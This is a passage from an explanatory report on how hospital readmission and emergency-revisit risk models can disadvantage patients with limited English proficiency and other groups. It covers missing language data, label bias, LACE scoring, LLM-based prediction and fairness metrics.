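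Dempsey, Raucher and colleagues, in *Preferred Language and Inpatient Mortality*, reviewed medical admissions to the Mount Sinai health system in New York in 2022. The records for 507 admissions, involving 294 patients, had no usable language. Some entries were empty, and others read "need to collect" or "unable to communicate". These patients died in hospital more often than patients with a recorded language, but the poster's summary gives no death rates, so the size of the difference is unclear. Dempsey and colleagues think that missing language often reflects how ill the patient was on arrival. This is plausible because a clerk can't ask an unconscious patient which language they prefer.

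The team searched charts for signs of interpreter use and identified the preferred language of 138 of the 294 patients. Of these, 28% preferred a language other than English, compared with 17% as originally recorded. The true share could be lower, because the method may detect non-English speakers more easily than English speakers. Still, studies that exclude patients with missing language data probably lose some of the sickest patients with LEP.

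The developer of a readmission model has no good way to handle patients whose language is unknown. Those who die in hospital never enter the data, because they cannot be readmitted, but the survivors are probably sicker than average. If the developer treats "unknown" as a separate language group, the group's coefficient will mostly measure severity of illness. Counting these patients as English speakers mixes the groups, as in the Toronto example, and leaving them out means the model learns nothing from them. The same problem affects other demographic fields. *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information* warns that results for a group can be wrong when they come only from people with complete records, and notes that about one in five people covered by Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, has no recorded race or ethnicity.

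*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), which uses public emergency data from MIMIC-IV, notes that primary language is available only for patients whom the hospital admitted. For patients sent home, researchers therefore cannot check whether a revisit model works as well for those with LEP, unless the patients also had a hospital stay at some point.

### Interpreter flags

Many hospital records have a separate field for whether the patient needs an interpreter. This field is closer to the ideal input for a model, and some researchers combine it with preferred language. Nine studies in the review *Association of Language Barriers With Perioperative and Surgical Outcomes* confirmed limited English proficiency with more than one kind of evidence, such as a recorded need for an interpreter or charges for interpreting.

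Heaney-Huls, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Electronic Health Record Data Collection Practices to Advance Standardization and Interoperability*, interviewed software developers, clinicians and officials about this field. All three developers, who together supplied record systems for more than 70% of American hospital beds, offered it. But hospitals did not usually link it to the standard codes that would let another hospital's software read it. The information often travelled as free text or by phone or fax, and one clinic reported that specialists' offices sometimes overlooked it. A model that uses only coded fields will miss information recorded or sent in these ways.

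Patients may also decline an interpreter who would help them. Heaney-Huls and colleagues list reasons such as worries about privacy, bad experiences with earlier interpreters, and a belief that the hospital will charge for the service even after staff say it is free. A "no" in the interpreter field therefore doesn't mean that the patient speaks English well.

Records of whether an interpreter took part are even less complete. *Gaps in Documenting Interpreter Service Utilization Among Emergency Department Clinicians* (Gottlieb, Naveed and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,665 visits by non-English speakers to a Chicago emergency department whose notes include a required interpreter field. Doctors documented an interpreter at 49.2% of these visits. They wrote that the patient had declined one at another 512 visits and that a family member had interpreted at 596. The remaining 1,770 visits, nearly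 a third, had no interpreter or explanation on record. Some of those patients may have had an interpreter who wasn't recorded, or a doctor who spoke their language. In *The Utility of Dot Phrases and SmartPhrases in Improving Physician Documentation* (Jaradeh, Hsiang and colleagues, 2024), most clinicians at a San Francisco emergency department said they used interpreters often or almost always, but the first audit found interpreter use documented in only 35% of charts.

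A developer who used documented interpreting to identify LEP would misclassify many patients. Patients who needed an interpreter and did not get one would count as English speakers, although they may be the most likely to go home with instructions they did not understand. Gottlieb and colleagues also found that doctors documented interpreters less often at weekends and for patients they admitted, so the errors vary with the circumstances of the visit.

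### Ethnicity and other stand-ins

A model that leaves out language still receives some of the same information from other fields. In the Chicago study, Hispanic or Latino patients made 76% of the visits by non-English speakers. Gottlieb and colleagues dropped ethnicity from their main analysis because it overlapped too much with language for them to separate the two effects. At New York University, Grabinski, Kader and colleagues used preferred language to fill in missing race and ethnicity data (*Decreasing missingness in race and ethnicity data by inclusion of preferred language*, 2025).

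Ethnicity predicts language much less well than language predicts ethnicity. A patient who prefers Spanish is very likely to be Hispanic, but a Hispanic patient may well have spoken English all her life. A model that includes ethnicity but not language gives both patients the same adjustment. If language is what affects the outcome, that adjustment will be too small for the Spanish speaker and too large for the English speaker. The surgical review excluded studies that relied only on ethnicity or country of birth to identify a language barrier. Insurance type and postcode are also linked to language, but they reflect income and access to care as well.

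### Histories taken across a language barrier

The least visible route is through the medical history. Even a model with no language variable depends on what the patient could tell the staff. If a language barrier kept the hypothetical patient and her doctor from discussing one of her chronic illnesses, and no earlier record mentioned it, her LACE score would fall below the threshold.

The evidence is mixed on how often language barriers leave gaps in patients' records. *Lost in translation?*, a German study of children treated by emergency crews before they reached hospital, found large differences. Crews recorded existing illnesses for 31% of foreign-language patients, compared with about half of German speakers. They recorded what had led to the emergency for 69% of foreign-language patients and 94% of German speakers. They recorded none of the background information the study looked for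 in a fifth of foreign-language cases, compared with 3% of German-speaking cases. The study had only 45 foreign-language patients, so a fifth is nine children.

An American study, *Obtaining History with a Language Barrier in the Emergency Department*, compared histories from 105 Spanish speakers and 648 English speakers and found almost no difference. Staff obtained a past medical history from 94% of each group, though they asked Spanish speakers more often what relieved their symptoms (45% against 30%). The different setting may explain some of the contrast, since an ambulance crew has less time and help than a hospital department. But the American study counted whether staff covered each topic, not whether they got a full or accurate answer.

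A patient's earlier records, if any exist, may fill some gaps. In *Quality of Serious Illness Communication with Hospitalized Limited English Proficient Patients*, inpatients with LEP were more likely than other inpatients to have no previous diagnoses on file in the health system. The patients with LEP were older on average, so better health is unlikely to explain the difference. A model that counts past diagnoses would treat many of them as healthier than they are.

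Clinical notes can also name the patient's language, but they often don't. *Inclusion of Language Preference in Clinical One-Liners* (Linares, Novoa-Laurentiev and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,336 admissions to a Boston hospital, all of patients whose records correctly flagged a preference for a language other than English. The opening line of the admission note, where doctors summarise who the patient is and what is wrong, mentioned language in only 21.2% of admissions. When it did, patients had 16% more interpreter sessions per day. The study was observational, so doctors who mentioned language may already have been more inclined to call interpreters. Linares and colleagues worry that a phrase such as "Vietnamese-speaking" could prompt readers to make assumptions about ethnicity or immigration.

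Written discharge instructions also differ. *Unveiling the gaps* compared emergency discharge papers for patients who preferred English with those for patients who preferred another language.

| Content of discharge papers | Preferred English | Preferred another language |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 88% | 77% |
| When to come back | 91% | 61% |
| New prescriptions or changes to medicines | 88% | 74% |
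| Written in the patient's preferred language | 99% | 55% |

A patient who doesn't know which symptoms should bring her back may return too late or when she doesn't need to. If instructions about these symptoms are missing from her discharge papers, their absence could become a proxy for limited English proficiency in a model that reads the papers, even if nobody mentioned language.

### Models that read the notes

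Large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, can process notes that older prediction models did not use. They easily detect a patient's language when a note mentions it. Linares and colleagues used GPT-4 to find such mentions in the opening lines of notes, and it missed none in a check of 1,000 lines.

Large language models were at first poor at clinical prediction. *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a conventional model trained on local data. On records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, the conventional model had an AUC of 0.847 and GPT-4 only 0.629. GPT-4 was the fairest of the three by the study's measures, but a model that predicts this poorly may make similar errors in every group. The study compared patients by race, sex and age, but not by language.

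Newer models have largely closed the gap. Liu, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction*, tried to predict which emergency patients would return within nine days and need admission. They used 100,000 visits to Weill Cornell Medicine in New York and 10,000 to Vanderbilt. A language model first read the notes and coded data and summarized how ill the patient was. It then estimated the risk from the summary and coded data, sometimes also using a few earlier cases whose outcomes were known.

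| | Weill Cornell | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Returns ending in admission | 1,247 of 100,000 visits | 106 of 10,000 visits |
| Best language model | 0.746 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 0.789 (GPT-5 mini) |
| Best conventional model, coded data only | 0.723 (CatBoost) | 0.799 (logistic regression) |

The figures for the models are AUCs. At Weill Cornell, the language model's advantage was small but statistically significant, and its higher AUC did not mean fewer missed patients. In a subset with 231 returns, Gemini identified 164 and CatBoost 172 at the cut-offs the team used. At Vanderbilt, a simple logistic regression did about as well as the language model, although the comparison is imprecise because there were only 106 returns.

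The paper's main text gives no results by language. It breaks results down only by how many other illnesses patients had, and its list of demographic inputs includes age, sex, race and ethnicity but not language. The closest information it gives is the ethnicity of patients identified by only one of the two models. Five of the 30 identified only by Gemini were Hispanic or Latino, as were five of the 38 identified only by CatBoost, and these numbers are far too small to compare. Weill Cornell's data might support a rough analysis by language, since it would include about 125 returning patients with LEP even if only one in ten had it. At the same rate, Vanderbilt's sample would include about 11. Ethnicity could not substitute for language at Vanderbilt, because it was unknown for 61% of visits.

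At Weill Cornell, about 24% of the summaries Gemini wrote contained at least one clinical fact, usually an illness, that the team could not match to the patient's data. If a model is more likely to add such facts when the notes are thin, patients with LEP could have more invented illnesses in their summaries. Liu and colleagues do not break the figure down by language.

One recent experiment tested how language models respond to a patient's language, though for triage, the decision about whom to treat first. Philip Jarrett and colleagues published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026 as *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization*. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), they paired emergency patients who had seemed about equally ill on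 arrival and asked three open-source models which patient was more likely to deteriorate. They then added details to the records and checked whether the answers changed.

*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports that adding a history of frequent emergency visits was among the most harmful changes, turning models away from the patient who later deteriorated in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%. Stigmatising wording was worse than a neutral description of the same history by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Adding race, language or insurance caused no consistent harmful shift.

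The result for language is mildly reassuring, but the experiment tested only how models react when a patient's language is mentioned in an otherwise identical record. A real patient with LEP may also have a shorter recorded history or an illness missing from the record. The findings also do not carry over directly to return prediction. Frequent emergency visits lowered a patient's priority in the triage experiment, but in LACE they add points and make a follow-up call more likely.

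## How do past visits, insurance and address carry disadvantage into a risk score?

A hospital wants to know who will need more care, but its records show only who came back. Whether patients come back also depends on their access to care and where they choose to go. If the recorded outcome measures need differently in different groups, a model trained to predict that outcome, called the label, will have *label bias*. The model's inputs can also be wrong, because people who struggle to get care have fewer visits, tests and diagnoses on record. A model may therefore underestimate how ill they are even when the outcome measures need equally well in every group.

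Insurance shows how label bias arises. Suppose 1,000 insured and 1,000 uninsured patients go home equally ill, and 200 in each group need the hospital again within 30 days. If 180 of the insured patients return but only 120 of the uninsured do, because the others fear the bill, the recorded return rates are 18% and 12%. A model that includes insurance will predict those rates correctly and rank the uninsured patients lower. A model without it will predict 15% for everyone, which fits the records less well but gives equal scores to equally ill patients. A developer who compared the two models on recorded returns would choose the one with insurance, which is more misleading about need. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how to choose inputs when the outcome is biased.

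Address can have a similar effect, because a patient who lives an hour away may go to a nearer hospital next time. Insurance may also affect where patients go. But *Emergency Department Utilization by Race, Ethnicity, Language, and Medicaid Status* used one health system's records, so it could not show whether patients with Medicaid went elsewhere more or less often than others.

### A model that predicted cost instead of illness

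The best-documented case of label bias involves a model that predicted spending, not readmission. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (*Science*, 2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied commercial software that American health systems and insurers used to choose patients for care management programmes, which offer help from dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people in the United States each year.

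The study compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs, to predict the cost of each patient's care in the next year. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for the programme and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

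Obermeyer's team compared Black and White patients who had the same score. If a score *R* is unbiased with respect to some outcome *Y*, the average outcome at each score is the same in both groups:

E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, White]

Black and White patients with similar risk scores had similar costs, but the Black patients were sicker. Among patients in the top 5% by score, care in the following year cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, less well controlled diabetes, and worse kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score, so the way doctors recorded diagnoses does not fully explain the difference.

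Both results can hold because care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The algorithm predicted costs accurately, so it made Black patients look healthier than they were. Lack of insurance cannot explain the lower costs, because every patient was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other reasons, including barriers such as transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors, but they could not separate these with their data.

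To estimate the effect on the programme, the team simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real model could not be expected to do as well, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year the algorithm was predicting. The team therefore trained three new models in the same way, each to predict a different outcome. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

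| Outcome used for training | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-scoring group. The model became worse at finding the most expensive patients but was almost as good at finding those with high avoidable costs.

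The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million commercially insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed the label the algorithm was trained to predict to a combination of health and cost, keeping the inputs and training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

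The doctors who made the final decisions corrected much less of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled in the programme, when the share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

A hospital may not need a large study to detect a biased label like this. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tested a method called AEquity on the same choice between total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions. A sample of 1,024 patients, balanced by race, was enough to identify the least biased of the three labels.

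Obermeyer discusses the industry's progress since 2019 in a KFF podcast episode, *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026). Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, notes that the evidence is deepest on bias against Black patients and has gaps for other groups. The 2019 paper gives no results by language, so it is only an assumption that patients with limited English proficiency (LEP) would show the same pattern.

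### Is a readmission a better measure of need?

This is probably true, at least for the Black patients in that study. Avoidable costs are the outcome in the table closest to a readmission, because they come from emergency visits and hospital stays. Training on them raised the Black share of the top group from 14.1% to 21.0%, a little over halfway to the share under the model trained on chronic conditions.

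The patients' use of care may explain this. The last two columns below divide the study's average yearly visits by the average number of chronic conditions, which was 1.90 for Black patients and 1.20 for White patients.

| | Black patients, per year | White patients, per year | Black patients, per condition | White patients, per condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient visits | 4.31 | 4.94 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
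| Emergency visits | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Hospital stays | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Relative to how ill they were, Black patients had far fewer outpatient visits than White patients but about as many emergency visits and hospital stays. A label based on hospital care may therefore understate Black patients' needs less than one based on all spending. The comparison is crude because some conditions are much more serious than others. The pattern may also not hold for uninsured people, who have more reason to avoid the hospital altogether.

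### How one emergency visit changes a LACE score

Counting past emergency visits can unfairly raise or lower a risk score. The hypothetical patient with heart failure reached the LACE threshold of 10 only because she had gone to the emergency department during an earlier bad spell. An equally ill patient who stayed at home, because she could not afford to miss work or had nobody to interpret for her, would score 9.

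A third patient is less ill but has no regular doctor. She went to the emergency department four times in six months for repeat prescriptions and minor problems that a clinic could have handled.

| LACE input | Sought emergency care | Stayed at home | No regular doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of stay | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Emergency admission | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Charlson index | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Emergency visits | 1 | 0 | 4 |
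| Total | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| Flagged at a threshold of 10? | Yes | No | Yes |

The hospital flags all of these patients except the one who stayed at home, even though she has already shown that she may not seek help when she gets worse. The patient with no regular doctor gets the highest score.

That score of 11 may be right. People who have used the emergency department tend to use it again, so she may well return, and an appointment with a regular doctor could help her a lot. But if the hospital can offer only a few nurse calls and treats the score as a measure of illness, she will get a call before a sicker patient. Her Charlson index may also be too low, because someone without a regular doctor is less likely to have had her illnesses diagnosed. In that case, the extra points for emergency visits partly make up for the points she didn't get for undiagnosed illnesses.

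Wang and colleagues cite evidence that Black patients and patients with low incomes are more likely to use emergency departments for routine care, which would tend to raise their LACE scores. For patients with LEP, it is unclear whether a language barrier raises or lowers the score. It could keep them away from the emergency department, or it could make clinic appointments so hard to arrange that the emergency department is their only option. A hospital could check which is more common among its own patients by comparing earlier emergency visits across language groups at the same Charlson index, although the comparison would be less reliable if the index misses diagnoses.

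### What the Johns Hopkins checklist found

In 2022, Wang and colleagues, most of them at Johns Hopkins University, published a checklist for examining these concerns in readmission models. It has 11 questions about six possible sources of bias. They used it to assess LACE, HOSPITAL, HATRIX and the readmission model in ACG, a widely used commercial system that bears Johns Hopkins's name. They chose HATRIX because its validation study had run for two and a half years and could show whether the model stayed accurate. For the assessment, they imagined a hospital that would use each model to plan follow-up care and was most concerned about Black patients and patients of low socioeconomic status.

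| Stage | Possible sources of bias | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Label bias; choices of model and inputs | All four models predict use of hospital care, not need. All rely on past use or recorded diagnoses. LACE and HOSPITAL have few inputs and may omit important ones. |
| Data | Unrepresentative training data; inputs that mean different things in different groups | Some patients' histories are split between providers. Tests and treatment depend on access. Hospitals define "unplanned" readmissions differently. |
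| Validation | No comparison between groups | No published study compared any of the four models' accuracy by race or socioeconomic status. |
| Use | Staff respond differently to the same score | Evidence for the usual LACE threshold is mixed. No study showed how any of the models affected clinical decisions. |

The least obvious problem in the assessment is a mismatch in prescription data. ACG's developers built it on insurance claims, which include a drug only if the patient collects it. Many hospitals run it on their electronic records, which include every drug a doctor prescribes. With those records, a model built on claims would count a heart drug the patient never collected as one they have at home. Black patients in the United States fill a smaller share of their prescriptions than White patients, so the switch changes their data more.

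Test results can have the opposite effect. Patients who get more tests have more abnormal results on record, so a model may give them a higher score simply because they have better access to care. Wang and colleagues raise this concern about all four models, but LACE uses no test results or drugs, so the concern hardly applies to it, and HOSPITAL uses only two blood tests.

The team judged that LACE and HOSPITAL had the greatest potential for bias, ACG the most uncertainty and HATRIX the fewest causes for concern. They warn that this does not make any of the models better or worse. They worked from published papers and measured no error rates, so a hospital can use the results to decide what to check, but not to estimate how many patients a model would miss. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* later measured error rates. The checklist could also be used for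 language, but the team did not assess language separately. They cite the Toronto study of patients with LEP as evidence about low socioeconomic status.

### Do missing diagnoses make predictions less fair?

In most models, an undiagnosed illness appears as a zero, just like an illness the patient does not have. *Health Insurance Is Associated with Decreased Odds for Undiagnosed Prediabetes* found that American adults with insurance were less likely to have undiagnosed diabetes or prediabetes. Diabetes counts towards the Charlson index, which is part of the LACE score, so a missed diagnosis can lower an uninsured patient's score.

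Insurance doesn't fully solve the problem. *Assessing ascertainment bias in atrial fibrillation across US minority groups* explains that some groups may seek or receive less care than others with comparable insurance, and lists language among the reasons. In England, where the National Health Service covers everyone, *Severe mental illness diagnosis in English general hospitals 2006-2017* found that hospitals more often failed to record severe mental illness in patients from Black African, Black Caribbean and some other ethnic minority backgrounds, and suggests language barriers as one possible explanation. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History*, which used records from two large American health systems, suggests that staff may take a less thorough family history through an interpreter. Neither of the last two studies tested its suggestion about language.

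Researchers rarely know which diagnoses are missing from patients' records, so it is harder to show that these gaps make predictions worse for some groups than for others. Emily Getzen, Qi Long and colleagues removed information from real records to imitate patients with different levels of access to care. They removed related items together, since a record that lacks a diabetes diagnosis will usually lack insulin too. Getzen and Long told Penn LDI that models that predicted later diagnoses did worse for patients with poor access, and that the effect seemed larger for Black patients than for White patients. They also say that earlier methods underestimated the harm because they ignored the links between items.

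Teeple, Smith and colleagues, in *Exploring the impact of missingness on racial disparities in predictive performance*, did the reverse and filled in missing information. They studied 61,782 visits to the Johns Hopkins Hospital emergency department in 2016 and 2017, using a version of TriageGO, software that helps nurses decide how urgently patients need care. One of its inputs is the problem list, where staff record a patient's illnesses. They ran the model with the problem list as it stood on arrival, then with the list from the end of the visit, including any hospital stay. The table gives the results for predicting hospital admission.

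| | Black patients | Non-Hispanic White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with an empty problem list on arrival | 35.6% | 36.3% |
| Visits with an empty list at the end | 24.1% | 20.4% |
| False negative rate, list on arrival | 41.7% | 38.5% |
| False negative rate, list at the end | 27.3% | 22.6% |
| False positive rate, list on arrival | 19.9% | 26.4% |
| False positive rate, list at the end | 22.6% | 31.6% |

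With fuller problem lists, the model missed far fewer admissions in both groups but raised more false alarms. The gap in false negative rates between the groups went from 3.1 to 4.7 percentage points, a change small enough to be due to chance. Teeple's team conclude that missing entries in the problem list are unlikely to cause a large racial gap in this model's performance.

That conclusion is limited because the final list includes only what staff found during the visit. They had less opportunity to diagnose Black patients, who more often left without being seen (15.1% against 12.6%) and were more often sent home from the emergency department (61.9% against 51.6%). Any illness still undiagnosed at the end of the visit could not affect the comparison. The overall improvement is probably also overstated. Admitted patients stay longer and collect more diagnoses, so a long final list is partly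 a sign that the admission has already happened. Teeple and colleagues got similar results when they did not update the entries for sepsis and acute kidney injury, which often develop during a stay, but this check only partly addresses the problem.

The two studies are compatible. Getzen and Long chose how much information to remove, so their results show how much harm missing records could do. Teeple and colleagues measured the effect of diagnoses that were missing at first and that one hospital later recorded. Both studies compared Black and White patients, and neither predicted readmissions or emergency revisits. The earlier finding that inpatients with LEP more often had no previous diagnoses on file is a reason to repeat this work comparing patients by language.

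### When staff judgement is an input

Some inputs record a decision about the patient rather than a fact about the illness. The triage score is an important example because a nurse assigns it within minutes of arrival, when little else may be on record. Most American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 for patients who need immediate lifesaving treatment to 5 for the least urgent.

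In *Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients*, Coggan, Bischops and colleagues analysed 339,400 visits to a children's emergency department in Boston between 2019 and 2024. They matched Black and Hispanic children with non-Hispanic White children who were similar in age, main complaint, first vital signs, insurance, neighbourhood deprivation and other respects.

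| Odds ratio compared with White children (95% interval) | Black children | Hispanic children |
|---|---|---|
| Triage score of 2 (emergent) | 0.70 (0.67–0.72) | 0.69 (0.67–0.72) |
| Triage score of 4 (less urgent) | 2.21 (2.11–2.30) | 2.03 (1.95–2.11) |
| Admission to hospital after a score of 2 | 0.86 (0.80–0.93) | 0.83 (0.78–0.89) |

The last row makes the results harder to interpret, because doctors admitted Black children with a score of 2 less often than White children with the same score. If nurses gave that score only to Black children who were sicker than the White children who received it, doctors should have admitted the Black children more often. Doctors may also have required more evidence of illness before admitting a Black child, or the Black children may have been less ill in ways that the matching did not capture. Coggan and colleagues favour unequal treatment as the explanation,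 partly because the differences were widest among children with normal vital signs, for whom staff have the most discretion. That is plausible, but differences the researchers could not measure would also matter most among those children.

The team then trained a model to predict admission. It had an AUC of 0.921 using only what was known at the start of the visit, and it relied most on the triage score. Each child's race was also an input. A less urgent score lowered the model's predictions more for Black and Hispanic children than for White children, while an emergent score raised them more for White children. Both the triage score and admission depend on staff decisions. If nurses underestimate how ill some children are and doctors then send those children home, the model's predictions will look accurate.

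The difference in admission between Black and White children also varied with insurance and distance from the hospital. Among children with public insurance, Black children had 0.68 times the odds of admission of similar White children, but among those with private insurance the ratio was 0.96. The ratio was 1.40 among the quarter of families living nearest the hospital and 0.70 among the quarter living furthest away. Distance was also among the model's most important inputs, perhaps because families travel further for specialist care. A model could therefore reproduce some of these differences through insurance and distance even if race were not an input.

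The model predicted admission, not returns, so its results do not show how a revisit model would behave. But a revisit model that included the triage score would use the same unequal scores. If a nurse gave a seriously ill child a score of 4 and a doctor sent the child home, the model could underestimate the child's risk of returning.

This study is one of the few here that reports results by language, though only for admission. Among White children, the odds of admission were 0.67 times as high for those from Portuguese-speaking families as for those from English-speaking families. Among Black children, the same ratio was 2.63, but the interval printed beside it is 1.52 to 1.73, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong. The paper does not compare triage scores by language, although Spanish speakers alone made 38,353 visits, probably enough for a useful comparison.

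## How is unfairness between groups measured, and why do the measures disagree?

Researchers measure unfairness by comparing a model's errors, or what its scores mean, between groups of patients. *What is Fair?* (Gao, Chou and colleagues, 2024), a review of fairness in health models, lists more than two dozen definitions of fairness. Five of them cover most of what a hospital needs to know, but a model can rarely satisfy all five, so two careful audits of the same model can reach opposite conclusions if they use different measures.

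### Five criteria

In the formulas below, P(*x* | *y*) means the share of patients with *y* who have *x*. Each criterion requires the share to be the same in every group.

- *Equal flagging rates* (statistical parity): P(flagged | group). If the rate is lower in one group, fewer of its members get follow-up calls, whether or not they need them.
- *Equal false negative rates* (equal opportunity): P(not flagged | returned, group). If the rate is higher in one group, more of its members who are heading back to hospital go without help.
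- *Equalized odds*: equal false negative rates and also equal false positive rates, P(flagged | did not return, group). A group with a higher false positive rate gets more calls that its members could have done without.
- *Equal positive predictive value* (predictive parity): P(returned | flagged, group). If the value is lower in one group, staff may learn to disregard flags for its members.
- *Calibration within groups*: P(returned | score = *s*, group) = *s*. If patients in one group return 25% of the time when the model predicts 20%, they have to be at higher risk than other patients to reach the same threshold.

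Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds because they considered equal flagging rates a poor test of fairness. A hospital could pass that test by flagging the sickest tenth of its English speakers and a random tenth of its patients with limited English proficiency (LEP). A model that predicted every return perfectly would fail the test if one group returned more often.

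For readmission, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, argue that equal false negative rates should come first, because a missed patient goes home without support and may get worse, while an unnecessary follow-up call mainly wastes staff time. That seems right for most hospitals, although when calls are scarce, an unnecessary one may take another patient's place. The priority would change if the flag led to something patients wanted to avoid. Much of the theory comes from criminal justice, where false positives do the most obvious damage because a high score can mean a longer sentence.

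### Why can't all the measures be equal?

The conflict became widely known through COMPAS, software that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have a high-risk rating. The developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings were compatible. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. When reoffending rates differ between groups, a tool with equal positive predictive values must have unequal error rates.

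The proof takes only a few steps. In a group of *N* patients, a share *p* return, and the model flags *Np*(1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. If those patients make up a share PPV (the positive predictive value) of everyone flagged, the model must also have flagged *Np*(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV patients who did not return. Dividing by the *N*(1 − *p*) patients who did not return gives the false positive rate:

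FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of *p*, their false positive rates cannot match. The table shows an example with a PPV of 40% and an FNR of 50%.

| | Group with a 10% return rate | Group with a 20% return rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Returned | 100 | 200 |
| Returned and flagged | 50 | 100 |
| All flagged | 125 | 250 |
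| Flagged but did not return | 75 | 150 |
| Did not return | 900 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 8.3% | 18.8% |

Chouldechova describes three ways to deal with this, each letting a different measure vary. In the next table, the developer leaves the group with a 10% return rate unchanged and adjusts the other group to match it on two measures.

| Measures kept equal | Measure that differs (10% group, 20% group) | Patients flagged in the 20% group |
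|---|---|---|
| PPV and false negative rate | False positive rate: 8.3%, 18.8% | 250 |
| PPV and false positive rate | False negative rate: 50%, 78% | 111 |
| Both error rates | PPV: 40%, 60% | 167 |

If flagged patients get a call from a nurse, the second option is clearly the worst, because it misses 156 of the 200 patients who return in order to spare others an unnecessary call. The first option gives the most calls to the group with the most returns, and few of its members are likely to object. The third satisfies equalized odds, but flagged patients in the second group are at higher risk on average, so the hospital is probably holding that group to a stricter standard. Equal flagging rates would be even harder to combine with equal false negative rates. If the hospital flagged only 125 patients in each group, 80% of those flagged in the second group would have to return for the model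 to find half of that group's 200 returning patients.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, without any threshold. If a model is calibrated within a group, its average prediction there equals the return rate *p*. Let *x* be the average score of patients who return and *y* the average score of those who do not. Then *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, which rearranges to:

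*y* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *x*)

Suppose a model's average predicted risk equals the actual return rate in each of two groups, and patients who return have an average predicted risk of 30% in both. Patients who do not return must then average 7.8% in a group with a 10% return rate and 17.5% in a group with a 20% return rate. Both averages can match across the groups only if the groups return equally often or the model predicts perfectly. This holds for any way of assigning risk, including a doctor's judgement.

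Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a model can come close to meeting all their conditions only if return rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The average difference in return rates between language groups is small. Chu and colleagues' pooled odds ratio corresponds to return rates of about 15% for English speakers and 16.4% for patients with LEP. With a PPV of 40% and an FNR of 50% in both groups, the false positive rates would be 13.2% and 14.7%. At a hospital with similar return rates, the difference between them would not explain a large gap in errors. The conflict is greater for some conditions. The Toronto heart failure patients returned to the emergency department at rates of 15% and 22%, which would give false positive rates of 13.2% and 21.2% with the same PPV and FNR.

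### Does a gap in error rates mean the model is unfair?

Groups with the same return rate can still have different error rates, because error rates also depend on how risk is spread within each group. The hypothetical groups below each have 1,000 patients and a return rate of 16%. The hospital flags anyone with a predicted risk of 20% or more.

| | English speakers | Patients with LEP |
|---|---|---|
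| Flagged | 200 patients at 40% risk; 80 return | 100 patients at 40% risk; 40 return |
| Not flagged | 800 patients at 10% risk; 80 return | 900 patients at 13.3% risk; 120 return |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 14.3% | 7.1% |
| False negative rate | 50% | 75% |

The model is calibrated in both groups and has the same positive predictive value in each, but it misses a far larger share of the returning patients with LEP. There are two different explanations for this gap.

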